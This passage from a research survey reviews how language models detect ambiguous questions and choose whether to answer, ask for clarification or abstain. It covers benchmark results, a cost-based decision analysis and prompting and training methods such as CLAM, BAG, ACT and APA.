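A model that answers the Jungle Book question with "Which film do you mean?" has recognised that the question has more than one reading and has acted on this, even though the user only asked for a name. Researchers test recognition by asking a model whether a question is ambiguous. They test behaviour by giving the model the question alone and counting how often it replies with a question of its own.

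### Judging whether a question is ambiguous

Cole and colleagues tested three ways of using PaLM to detect the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. They checked whether the model restated a question before answering it, as the ambiguous examples in its prompt did. They measured how much its ten sampled answers disagreed. They also separately prompted it to label each question "Ambiguous" or "Unambiguous". The best method was right 58% of the time, while calling every question ambiguous would have been right 53% of the time. Even this small advantage is doubtful, because according to the appendix no method raised precision (the share of flagged questions that really were ambiguous) above 53%, and a method with that precision can't have an accuracy above 53%.

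Cole and colleagues think ambiguity is hard to detect partly because people who type a question into a search engine believe they have given enough information, so the wording rarely shows that something is missing. For example, the answer to "Who won more games between the Packers and the Bears?" depends on the date, which the question doesn't mention. They also argue that ambiguity depends on the interpreter as well as the question. If so, no detector can match one group's labels perfectly.

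Asking a model to list answers works better than asking it whether a question is ambiguous. Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, gave Llama 2 chat models each question with a relevant passage and asked several times for all plausible answers. They counted how often each answer appeared, then computed the entropy of the answers that passed various minimum counts. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) used these entropies to predict whether the question was ambiguous. They had only six labelled examples, so they held back each in turn as the test question and put different selections of the others in the prompt, which produced up to 720 training cases.

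The table shows accuracy with the 70-billion-parameter model on general questions (ASQA), questions about financial reports (PACIFIC) and questions in conversations (Abg-CoQA).

| Method | ASQA | PACIFIC | Abg-CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the question is ambiguous | 48.8% | 53.6% | 47.0% |
| Sampling repetition | 51.6% | 54.6% | 51.6% |
| Entropy above a threshold | 61.6% | 59.9% | 62.0% |
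| Random forest | 64.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% |

The random forest's advantage over a simple entropy threshold comes from ignoring rare answers, which are often wrong. For example, when asked who sang "Climb Every Mountain" in the film of *The Sound of Music*, the model gave answers that included the songwriters, Rodgers and Hammerstein. The threshold method classified the question as ambiguous because the answers varied, but the variation came from the model's lack of knowledge. On ASQA, the random forest reduced the share of all questions that were clear but wrongly flagged as ambiguous from 32.1% to 25.4%. Fewer than half of the questions were clear, so it still flagged more than half of the clear ones. When Shi and colleagues replaced the correct passages with ones from a search system, accuracy on ASQA fell to 58.6%, close to the score for calling every question ambiguous.

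Lee and colleagues also try to find which words cause the ambiguity. In one of their examples, a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and the question is whether he went to make a deposit. He could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a business or a riverside. Their method, ShaQ, uses one model to pick out the ambiguous phrases and a second to write several clarifications of each. A third answers the question under every combination of clarifications, and a fourth groups the answers by meaning.

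ShaQ then divides the total ambiguity among the phrases using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A phrase's Shapley value is the average drop in entropy from clarifying it, across every order in which the phrases could be clarified. Suppose that clarifying only the man lowers the entropy of the answers by 0.3 nats, clarifying only the bank lowers it by 0.1, and clarifying both lowers it by 0.6. Clarifying the man then lowers entropy by 0.3 if done first and by 0.5 if done second, so his Shapley value is 0.4. The bank's is the average of 0.1 and 0.3, or 0.2. The two values add up to 0.6, which is the mutual information that Hou and colleagues use to measure ambiguity.

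On AmbigQA, ShaQ's total score detected ambiguous questions with a ROC-AUC of 0.658 when GPT-4 supplied the answers, compared with 0.607 for Hou and colleagues' method. With GPT-5.4-mini, ShaQ scored slightly lower than Hou and colleagues' method, at 0.636 against 0.646. ShaQ did much better on AmbiEnt, a set of sentence pairs in which an ambiguous wording affects whether one sentence follows from the other. With GPT-5.4-mini, it reached 0.777 there, compared with 0.554 for Hou and colleagues' method. One possible reason is that many AmbigQA questions lack a detail, such as a year, and contain no phrase with two meanings. Even the classifier that Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained on human labels reached about 0.73 on AmbigQA.

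### Ten models on 1,000 questions

Su and Cardie used the same sample of 1,000 AmbigQA questions to test whether models recognise ambiguity and how they behave when asked to answer. In the recognition test, the prompt defined ambiguity and asked the models to judge whether each question was ambiguous and explain their judgement. In the behaviour test, the models were asked to answer each question, and a separate model, GPT-5-nano, recorded whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

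The table gives the results without retrieved passages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it, so a model that guesses or always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged clear | Balanced accuracy | Asks, ambiguous | Asks, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 61.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 59.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
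| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 54.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 39.5% | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 50.8% | 55.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 58.6% | 59.9% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 62.2% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 53.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 31.8% | 50.8% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 36.7% | 52.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

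(Su and Cardie call the Claude models version 3.5, but the identifiers in their appendix belong to version 4.5.)

Eight of the ten models labelled at least 60% of the ambiguous questions correctly, but none asked about more than 5% of them, a pattern Su and Cardie call "knowing but not showing". Seven of the ten answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered the fewest, at 85.7%, and almost none of its remaining responses counted as a refusal or a question.

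The second half of the pattern is much better supported than the first. GPT-4o labelled 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also labelled 62% of the clear ones that way, and 65% of the rewritten questions, which AmbigQA's annotators had worded to have a single reading. Balanced accuracy ranges from 51% to 62% across the models, so most of them can barely tell the two kinds of question apart. If GPT-4o asked for clarification whenever it labelled a question ambiguous, it would ask about most clear questions too.

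These figures may understate what the models recognise. The prompt defined an ambiguous question broadly, as any that could refer to different entities, periods or contexts, and a model that applied this literally would flag many questions that raters considered clear. Some of the human labels are also wrong. However, a model can correctly judge a question ambiguous for the wrong reason. Su and Cardie had GPT-5 sort the explanations that models gave for their correct judgements of ambiguous questions. Compared with people, almost all the models attributed the ambiguity to shared names too often and to scope too rarely (whether "fighting in WWI" means a continent or a single battle, for instance).

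The behaviour test has weaknesses too. Su and Cardie asked the models to answer the question directly, which discourages clarifying questions. GPT-5-nano's labels were also inconsistent. It labelled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as containing a refusal, but only 91.7% as containing an answer and nothing else. Even if all the remaining responses contained a clarifying question, GPT-4.1 would have asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous questions.

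Permission to decline ambiguous questions seems to have little effect. In an additional run with a setting called "refuse if ambiguous", accuracy on the ambiguous questions fell by no more than 5 points for nine of the models and by 8 for Claude Haiku. If the models had declined most of the questions they judged ambiguous in the other test, their accuracy would probably have fallen much further.

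Retrieved passages made the models more accurate and less likely to ask for clarification. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. On ambiguous questions, the rate of asking for clarification fell from 2.3% to 0.3% for Claude Sonnet and from 4.9% to 2.4% for Claude Haiku. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat a passage as a sign that the question is answerable, since most models also judged more questions clear when given one.

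But the passages helped the models distinguish the two kinds of question. Balanced accuracy rose for nine of the ten models, from an average of 56% to 60%, because they gained more on clear questions than they lost on ambiguous ones. Claude Haiku also targeted its clarifying questions better. Without passages, it asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. With them, it asked for clarification on 0.5% of the clear questions and 2.4% of the ambiguous ones.

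### Newer models

Most of the models in that study are old by the standards of late 2026. Recent evidence on asking for clarification comes mainly from agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks with complete instructions and wrote six incomplete versions of each, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. For example, one complete instruction is to give an exact count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous version is to give a suitable summary, and another version names the file without specifying what to produce.

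One study tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, in each of four harnesses (programs that supply a model with context and run its tools). When instructions were incomplete, the agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% of runs in the fourth, NullClaw. Average rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, so a model's tendency to ask depends heavily on its harness.

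Agents seem to ask less when a goal is ambiguous than when it is missing. Huang and colleagues estimated the value of the agents' questions by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result when the instructions were complete. This raised success from 25.0% to 31.6% for ambiguous goals and from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing ones. With complete instructions, the agents succeeded 76.5% of the time. If runs that contained a question almost never succeeded before the replacement, the agents must have asked in about a tenth of the runs with ambiguous goals and a third of those with missing goals. Agents may ask less about ambiguous goals because they can still act on an ambiguous instruction.

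Agents ask for clarification more often when they have a dedicated tool for it, though not all of them use the tool. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, 2026) gave three models such a tool for office tasks with missing information and ran 100 sessions with each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". This label seems harsh because every task lacked some information, although agents could complete some of the tasks anyway.

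The questions also came late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first halfway through. In a separate experiment on short tool-use tasks, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing goal at fixed points. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.78 if they supplied it after 10% of the work, 0.44 if they supplied it halfway through, and 0.40 if they never did.

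### Does reasoning help?

A model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunity to detect missing information. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared open reasoning models from six families with their ordinary instruction-tuned versions. Some of the questions were school mathematics problems with one quantity removed, and others were unanswerable for different reasons, such as a false premise. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to abstain if so. Asking for clarification, hedging and admitting ignorance all counted as abstaining.

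The reasoning models were worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones, while the instruction-tuned versions showed the opposite pattern. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their text, but they kept going and often gave an answer anyway. This is more direct evidence of "knowing but not showing" than two separate prompts can give, because the recognition and the answer appear in the same response. Still, a model may mention a possible gap without concluding that the question is unanswerable.

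Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that people did better than the reasoning models, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The 83 people in the analysis first chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", which tests recognition, while the models had to abstain in a free response.

*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) reports a similar failure on incomplete mathematics problems. Reasoning models asked for the missing information about 25% of the time when they received only the problem, and about 50% of the time when the prompt told them to ask. In some failures, the final answer didn't follow from the model's reasoning. When the models did ask a question, it was usually about the information that was missing.

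The evidence is mixed. In a dialogue task from *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), Llama 2 13B generated 276 questions with an ordinary prompt and up to 327 when the prompt encouraged reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 8B, a reasoning model, generated 354. But Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a specialised reasoning model, generated the most, 383, so the differences may have more to do with model size or training data than with reasoning. The totals include irrelevant questions.

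### Readings that a model does not know

Models may also fail to ask because they haven't learned that a question has more than one reading. Tang and colleagues therefore separate world ambiguity from model ambiguity. The Jungle Book question, for example, is unambiguous to a model that learned only about the 2016 film.

This measure of model ambiguity relies on a strict definition of a clarification, which must meet the requirements of uniqueness, faithfulness and answer equivalence. "Who voiced the snake in Disney's *The Jungle Book*?" lacks uniqueness because it could refer to either of two Disney films, so it still has two answers. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" is clear but lacks faithfulness because it is about a different character. Answer equivalence means that a clarification can say either "the snake" or "Kaa", since the answer is the same.

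Together, these requirements match each correct answer with exactly one group of equivalent clarifications, provided that every answer has at least one. One can therefore go from an answer to its clarification and back. CircleClar tests whether a model can do this by having it write a clarified question for each answer it lists and then answer that question from scratch. Tang and colleagues had each model make six lists and answer each clarified question ten times. They kept an answer only if the model gave it again at least six times.

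Suppose the lists for the Jungle Book question contain three names, one of which is wrong. (Ben Kingsley voiced the panther in the 2016 film.)

| Candidate | Film named in the clarified question | Ten new answers | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling Holloway | 1967 | Holloway 9, another name 1 | Yes |
| Scarlett Johansson | 2016 | Johansson 7, Kingsley 3 | Yes |
| Ben Kingsley | 2016 | Johansson 7, Kingsley 3 | No |

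Two answers remain, so the question is ambiguous for this model.

On AmbigQA, 23% of the answers Qwen3-30B-A3B gave in a single list were in the reference set. CircleClar raised this share, the precision, to 48%, while the share of the reference set recovered fell only from 79% to 75%. With GPT-5.5, CircleClar raised precision only from 55% to 58%, and it found exactly the right set of answers for 20% of the questions, compared with 17% for a single list.

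An older approach does better than CircleClar with strong models. Tang and colleagues adapted Hou and colleagues' method, which writes clarifications first and then answers them, to produce a set of answers. With GPT-5.5 on AmbigQA, this version had an F1 of 69, compared with 49 for CircleClar. Tuning its threshold for each model and dataset gave the older method an advantage, but it also recovered far more of the reference answers (83% compared with 61%). CircleClar can only check answers that appear in its first lists, and GPT-5.5's lists often left out answers that the model could give when the question was clear.

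CircleClar also counts only readings that the model can answer. A model might correctly identify two films but be unable to name who played the snake in the second. Asking which film the user means would still be sensible, but CircleClar would find only one answer.

If a model doesn't know about the second film, no method based on its own answers will reveal the ambiguity. Its samples will agree, its clarifications will all describe the same film, and it will find no gap when it reasons about the question. Training it to ask for clarification here would mean training it to ask about questions that look clear to it, including many that are clear. A retrieved passage about the other film could supply the missing reading. A model can notice some other ambiguities without knowing the possible answers, such as the missing country and year in "Who was the president?"

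Missing knowledge is common, but it can't explain most of the cases in which the models Su and Cardie tested failed to ask for clarification. They also gave the models clear rewrites of each ambiguous question. GPT-4.1 answered every rewrite correctly for 21.4% of the ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on only 0.3%. All ten models asked for clarification less often than they answered every rewrite correctly. A model that can answer each version when it is stated clearly may still not identify them all when given the original question, as GPT-5.5's incomplete lists show.

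## When should a model answer, ask or abstain, and how can it learn to?

A model that receives the Jungle Book question can name an actor, ask which film the user means, or decline to answer. The best choice depends on how likely each answer is to be correct, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how much a question would inconvenience the user.

### The value of each choice

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs w, a question to the user costs c, and abstaining is worth 0. In the running example, Sterling Holloway is the answer the user needs with probability 0.54, so answering at once is worth

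0.54 − 0.46w

If the model asks, it learns which film the user means. Adding the 1967 and 2016 films together, its accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, so asking is worth

0.74 − 0.26w − c

Asking is better than answering when 0.20(1 + w) is greater than c. The 0.20 is the gain in accuracy, and it is multiplied by 1 + w because turning a wrong answer into a right one earns 1 and avoids losing w.

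A model can also ask and then abstain if the user names the 2016 film, which it knows less well. An answer about that film is worth 0.5 − 0.5w, which is negative when w is above 1. Asking and then answering only about the 1967 film is worth 0.54 − 0.06w − c. The table uses c = 0.3.

| Cost of a wrong answer, w | Answer now | Ask, then answer | Ask, then answer only about the 1967 film | Abstain | Best choice |
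|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0 | Answer now |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 | Ask |
| 2 | −0.38 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0 | Ask, but abstain on the 2016 film |
| 5 | −1.76 | −0.86 | −0.06 | 0 | Abstain |

If the model had to answer after every reply, abstaining at once would be best when w is 1.7 or more. Letting it abstain after a reply raises that threshold to 4.

Listing both answers is often better still. If users ignore the half about the other film, "Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film, Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film" is worth 0.74 − 0.26w, minus a little for the effort of reading a longer answer. That beats asking whenever reading a few more words is less work than replying to a question. The model could also name Holloway for the 1967 film and say that it isn't sure about the 2016 one. This is worth 0.54 − 0.06w, which stays positive until w reaches 9. Listing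 is less practical when a question has dozens of interpretations, as "Who was the president?" does, or when each answer would take an agent an hour of work.

Asking the user to clarify an ambiguous question isn't always worthwhile. If 95% of users meant the 1967 film, asking would raise the model's accuracy only from 85.5% to 88%. The gain is also small when the model doesn't know the answer under either reading. A well-calibrated confidence score, such as one trained with a scoring-rule reward, can provide the probability that the model is right without asking (0.54 in the calculation), but the decision also depends on how accurate the model would be after the user replies (0.74).

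Developers' published policies describe a similar trade-off without putting numbers on it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking. In ordinary conversation, where mistakes do little harm, it favours making an educated guess and stating the assumptions. It also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous and to convey no more or less confidence than they have.

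### Prompting a model to ask

Models rarely ask for clarification by default, and an early remedy was to split the decision into several prompts. *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) did this with a version of GPT-3. One prompt gave examples of clear and ambiguous questions, and the method used the probability of the word "True" as a score for whether a new question was ambiguous. If it was, the model wrote a clarifying question, then answered with the user's reply in its prompt. A second language model, which could see the full question, played the user.

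The CLAM paper tested its method on 200 clear trivia questions and an ambiguous version of each, made by replacing a name or phrase with something vaguer, as in "Where in England was she born?" If the model asked for clarification on a clear question, a right answer earned only 0.8 points. The model scored 34% by default, 48% when it always asked, and 54% with CLAM. Without the penalty, always asking scored 53.5% and CLAM 54.8%, so CLAM's advantage over always asking comes mostly from avoiding needless questions. The change in CLAM's score suggests that it asked needlessly about roughly 7% of the clear questions it answered correctly.

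However, Kuhn and colleagues avoided AmbigQA because its ambiguities are subtle and harder to spot than a pronoun that refers to nobody.

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, try to predict how much a clarifying question would help. They want a score that is high when the model would answer wrongly now but correctly after a clarification. Their method, Intent-Sim, has the model write a clarifying question and then simulate ten user replies to it. The score is the semantic entropy of the replies. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asks whether the user means awards won or nominations. In their example, 80% of the simulated replies choose awards won and 20% choose nominations, so the entropy is 0.50 nats.

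The table shows how well three scores identified the AmbigQA questions on which clarification improved the answer. The figures are ROC-AUC, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Likelihood of the answer | Entropy of sampled answers | Intent-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.628 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.510 | 0.532 | 0.501 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.551 | 0.552 | 0.570 |

Zhang and Choi also tested translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Intent-Sim had the highest ROC-AUC in four of six combinations of task and model, but no method exceeded 0.63 in any of them. One likely reason is that Intent-Sim measures only how much the simulated users disagree, not whether the model could answer once it knew what they meant.

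Instead of a cost c, they set a budget that lets the system ask about a fixed share of inputs, starting with those that score highest. With a budget of 30% on AmbigQA, GPT-3 got 49% of the improvement it would have got from asking about every question. Ranking inputs by the entropy of GPT-3's sampled answers worked equally well. The clarifying questions came from GPT-3.5, which could see all the annotated readings, so the results measure how well a system chooses when to ask, not how well it writes the questions.

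### Showing a model its own answers

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) proposes Belief-Augmented Generation (BAG), in which a model reads a sample of its own answers before deciding how to respond. The model first generates ten answers that the user doesn't see. It then receives the question and the ten answers in a new prompt, with instructions to answer if they agree, ask if they reflect different readings of the question, and abstain if they contradict each other on the facts. In a longer version, BAG+, the model samples ten more answers after the user's reply and then either answers or abstains. The prompt for this last step instructs it to answer only if more than 70% of the samples agree.

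In one example, Qwen3-14B was asked who plays the queen in *Game of Thrones*. Its samples included both Emilia Clarke and Lena Headey, so it asked which queen the user meant. The simulated user named Margaery Tyrell, whom the model had not suggested, and nine of the ten new samples correctly gave Natalie Dormer.

They tested six models on 1,832 AmbigQA questions. For each ambiguous question, they randomly chose one annotated reading as the one the user meant. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user and judged the answers. The table gives accuracy. "Choices only" means the model could answer, ask or abstain but didn't see its samples. The last column gives the range over three versions of the BAG+ prompt.

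| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer to a human rewrite | Choices only | BAG+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.9% | 36.3% | 41.5% | 41.7–44.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 45.3% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 54.9–55.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 24.7% | 25.2% | 29.5% | 39.8–52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 33.7% | 34.6% | 40.8–60.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 42.8% | 58.8–63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 68.7% | 67.4% | 68.4–69.8% |

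The last two columns leave out questions on which the model abstained, so they can't be compared directly with the others. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and then abstains on 33 of the 60 it would have got wrong. Its accuracy rises to 60% (40 of 67), even though it gives no more right answers. Reports of accuracy therefore need to include coverage, the share of questions the model answers. Baan and colleagues found that abstaining was the main source of improvement for the Qwen models, while the three choices contributed more evenly for Gemini.

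Their other figures allow a rough estimate of how often the models answered immediately. They grouped the questions by what the model did under BAG and checked how accurate its ordinary direct answers were in each group.

| Model | Accuracy where it chose to answer | Accuracy where it chose to ask | Accuracy where it chose to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 68.5% | 16.5% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.3% | 33.5% | 19.5% |

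Qwen3-14B must have answered a little under half of the questions directly for these groups to average out to the overall accuracy of 40.1%. For Gemini, the share is about four fifths. The models tended to answer directly when they were more likely to be right.

They were much worse at choosing which questions to ask about. When Qwen3-14B asked for clarification under BAG, annotators considered 61% of the questions ambiguous, compared with 54% when it answered directly. Both models chose better without the samples. The share of their clarification requests that concerned ambiguous questions was then 69% for Qwen3-14B and 77% for Gemini, compared with 61% and 64% with the samples. Seeing their own answers seems to have helped these models notice that they might be wrong, but not recognize whether ambiguity was the reason.

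Baan and colleagues observed that a model that had made up several actors' names sometimes invented film adaptations to account for them, then asked the user which adaptation they meant. Models asked clarifying questions especially often when the prompt told them to find a reading of the question for each group of answers, because they can nearly always think of such a reading.

The column for human rewrites shows how much a perfect clarification would help. The rewrites raised Gemini's accuracy by 9.6 points but Qwen3-8B's by only 0.6, because the smaller model often lacked the knowledge needed to answer even the clarified question. In the earlier calculation, with c = 0.3, asking about every question would be worthwhile for Gemini if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded about 2, and for Qwen3-8B only if it exceeded 49. Clarification also reduced the entropy of Gemini's answers by 54%,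 compared with 16% for Qwen3-8B and under 2% for OLMo 3 7B.

Gemini had little to gain from seeing its samples, since the choices alone had already raised its accuracy to 67.4%. BAG also takes more computation, because it requires ten extra answers and a long prompt, and BAG+ can double that. Asking for one-sentence samples makes the open models' samples up to ten times shorter. But short samples often leave out phrases such as "in the United States", which show how the model has interpreted the question.

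A later test by Tang and colleagues was less favourable. They counted how many valid answers each model could reliably give when the question was clear. The correct choice was to abstain if there were none, answer if there was one, and ask if there were two or more. In most settings, BAG scored close to a policy that makes the same choice every time. Stating the rule in the prompt helped little. Their own method, CircleClar, did best overall, but it had an advantage because it chooses by the same rule.

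That rule ignores the consequences of each choice and how common each reading is. A model that knows the casts of both Jungle Book films is supposed to ask which one the user means, even if 95% of users mean the 1967 film. Some of BAG's "mistakes" may therefore have been sensible decisions, but the result still supports the finding that its clarifying questions were poorly targeted.

### Training on how the conversation turns out

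Preference training may discourage models from asking questions, because people usually rank responses without seeing how the conversation continues. A complete answer that guesses which film the user meant can look better than a question that leaves the user without an answer. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) instead ranks each response by what happens after the user replies.

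They started with three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and used SFT to teach them to write clarifying questions. Each model then wrote six candidate clarifying questions for each user question. They simulated one user for each annotated answer, had each user reply to each candidate, and had another model answer the user's question given that reply. A candidate's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. They then used DPO to train each model to favour higher-scoring candidates.

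One version of the model could also answer directly. A direct answer's score was the share of users for whom it was right, and ties went to the direct answer. For the Jungle Book question, "Sterling Holloway" is right for one of two users and scores 0.5. Asking which film they mean scores 1 if the model can answer for both films. If it knows only the 1967 cast, asking also scores 0.5, so the direct answer is preferred. This discourages the model from asking when it couldn't use the reply.

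The ranking treats all readings as equally common, and the inconvenience of asking a question affects it only when there is a tie. Even if 95% of users meant the 1967 film, a model that could name both casts correctly would learn to ask which film they meant.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA. F1, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the answers the simulated users received match the ones they expected.

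| Model | Share of questions it asks about | F1, clear | F1, ambiguous | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 0% | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, SFT only | 100% | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, ordinary reward model | 100% | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, trained on later turns | 100% | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Can ask or answer, SFT only | 40% | 35.3 | 23.5 | 28.2 |
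| Can ask or answer, trained on later turns | 57% | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

Ranking clarifying questions by their outcomes raised F1 by about 5 points over SFT alone, while an ordinary reward model slightly lowered it. The gain was only about 1 point when the model could also choose to answer directly.

Surprisingly, asking also helped on clear questions. Compared with direct answers, the best model that always asks gained 11.7 points on clear questions and 12.5 on ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that clarifying questions help a model find the right answer in general. The simulated user's knowledge of the expected answer could also explain the gains. The researchers rejected replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still hint at it, which a real user who doesn't know the answer could not do.

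The models also asked many needless clarifying questions. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask for clarification did so for 56% of the questions, and its choices matched the human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time. These figures imply that it asked for clarification on roughly 58% of the ambiguous questions and 53% of the clear ones. Asking for clarification on every question would have matched the labels 60% of the time.

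Those labels don't reflect whether the model can answer correctly, so Zhang and colleagues also measured whether it answered directly when the question was clear and its direct answer was right. It scored 61.9%, compared with 55.4% for a model that gave the same number of direct answers at random. They also trained a separate model to predict when to ask. The separate model matched the human labels better, at 59.0%, but led to a slightly lower F1.

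### Learning from the opposite choice

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses DPO and simulated users, but its method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), starts from conversations in which the right action is known. Where the assistant should ask a clarifying question, a large model writes a response that answers instead, and vice versa. Each of these responses is paired with the original, which is treated as the preferred one.

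These pairs then change during training. The model writes its own response, and a classifier checks whether it asks or answers. If the model takes the wrong action, its response becomes the rejected one in the pair. If it rightly asks, a simulated user replies until the model gives an answer. The exchange becomes the preferred response if that answer is good enough and the rejected one if it isn't.

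In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the total liabilities of a company called IMFT, but the table has columns for both 2018 and 2019. After SFT alone, the model gave the 2019 figure. After ACT, it asked which year the user meant, was told 2018, and gave the correct figure.

The next table shows results on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial reports, with 50 conversations for training. The model is Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral-7B that already had preference training. The middle column averages the F1 scores for asking and for answering, so needless questions lower it. The last column measures the quality of answers that followed a clarifying question.

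| Training | Choice of action | Answers after a question |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| Ordinary DPO | 59.4 | 35.6 |
| ACT with actions chosen at random | 63.2 | 32.8 |
| ACT without the model's own responses | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| ACT without simulated conversations | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Most of the improvement in deciding when to ask comes from contrasting the right action with the wrong one and including the model's own mistakes. The simulated conversations mainly improve what the model does with the reply. With 250 training conversations, the methods were much closer, with SFT scoring 86.9, ordinary DPO 87.7 and ACT 89.6.

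On Abg-CoQA, the set of questions about a passage, ACT trained on 250 conversations chose the right action 86.2% of the time. A model that never asked would do slightly better, because about 88% of the test questions are clear. ACT's averaged F1 was 53.3, compared with about 47 for never asking, so it found some of the ambiguous questions but also asked for clarification when the question was clear.

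Choosing the right action was very easy on the third dataset, AmbigSQL, which Chen and colleagues made by systematically altering clear database requests. SFT on 100 conversations was enough for 97% accuracy, and ACT reached 99%. A model may learn to spot these alterations without learning much about ambiguity in general. Writing the database query was harder. After ACT on 250 conversations, the model's queries gave the right result 52% of the time. A prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro got the right result 70% of the time, though it chose the right action less often (79%).

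ACT also depends on the labels in its training conversations. Chen and colleagues warn that mistaken labels could teach a model to ask unnecessary questions.

### Training on what the model finds ambiguous

Human labels can be a poor guide to when a particular model should ask, since the model may not know all the readings of a question. Zhang and colleagues found some support for using a model's own answers instead. When they generated clarifying questions for SFT from answers sampled from Llama 2, the final Llama 2 model had an F1 of 28.3, compared with 25.9 when they used human-annotated answers. Combining the two raised F1 to 32.8.

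*Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024) introduces a training method called Alignment with Perceived Ambiguity (APA). The model first rewrites a question to make it more specific. APA then compares the model's average uncertainty about each token before and after the rewrite. A large drop suggests that the model had information that narrowed down the question, so APA treats the question as ambiguous for that model. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to ask for clarification of such questions.

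A model that knows both Jungle Book films should become more certain when it adds "in the 1967 film". If it knows only the 2016 film, adding the year should make little difference, and it learns to answer directly. Certainty should also change little when the question is clear but the model can't answer it, which helps to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge. The method works only if the rewrite keeps to the original question. If the model invents a detail that makes it more certain, APA will treat a clear question as ambiguous.

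The evaluation of APA counts a clarification request as an error when the question is clear, so it penalises needless requests as heavily as wrong answers. *CLAM* took off only a fifth of the score for them. In many real conversations, the right penalty probably lies between the two.

### Training a model to list readings

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to list several readings with their answers instead of asking the user which one they meant. Saparina and Lapata's method in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* needs training questions with all their valid answers, but it doesn't need clarifying questions or written-out readings. As with their prompts, the model lists up to five answers, each with its reading.

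The reward depends on whether the question is ambiguous. A program pairs the model's answers with the valid ones, each used at most once, so that their total similarity is as high as possible. Similarity is 1 or 0 for database queries, depending on whether they return the same result, and the overlap in words for other answers. The rewards are

ambiguous question: total similarity ÷ number of valid answers

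clear question: total similarity ÷ number of answers given

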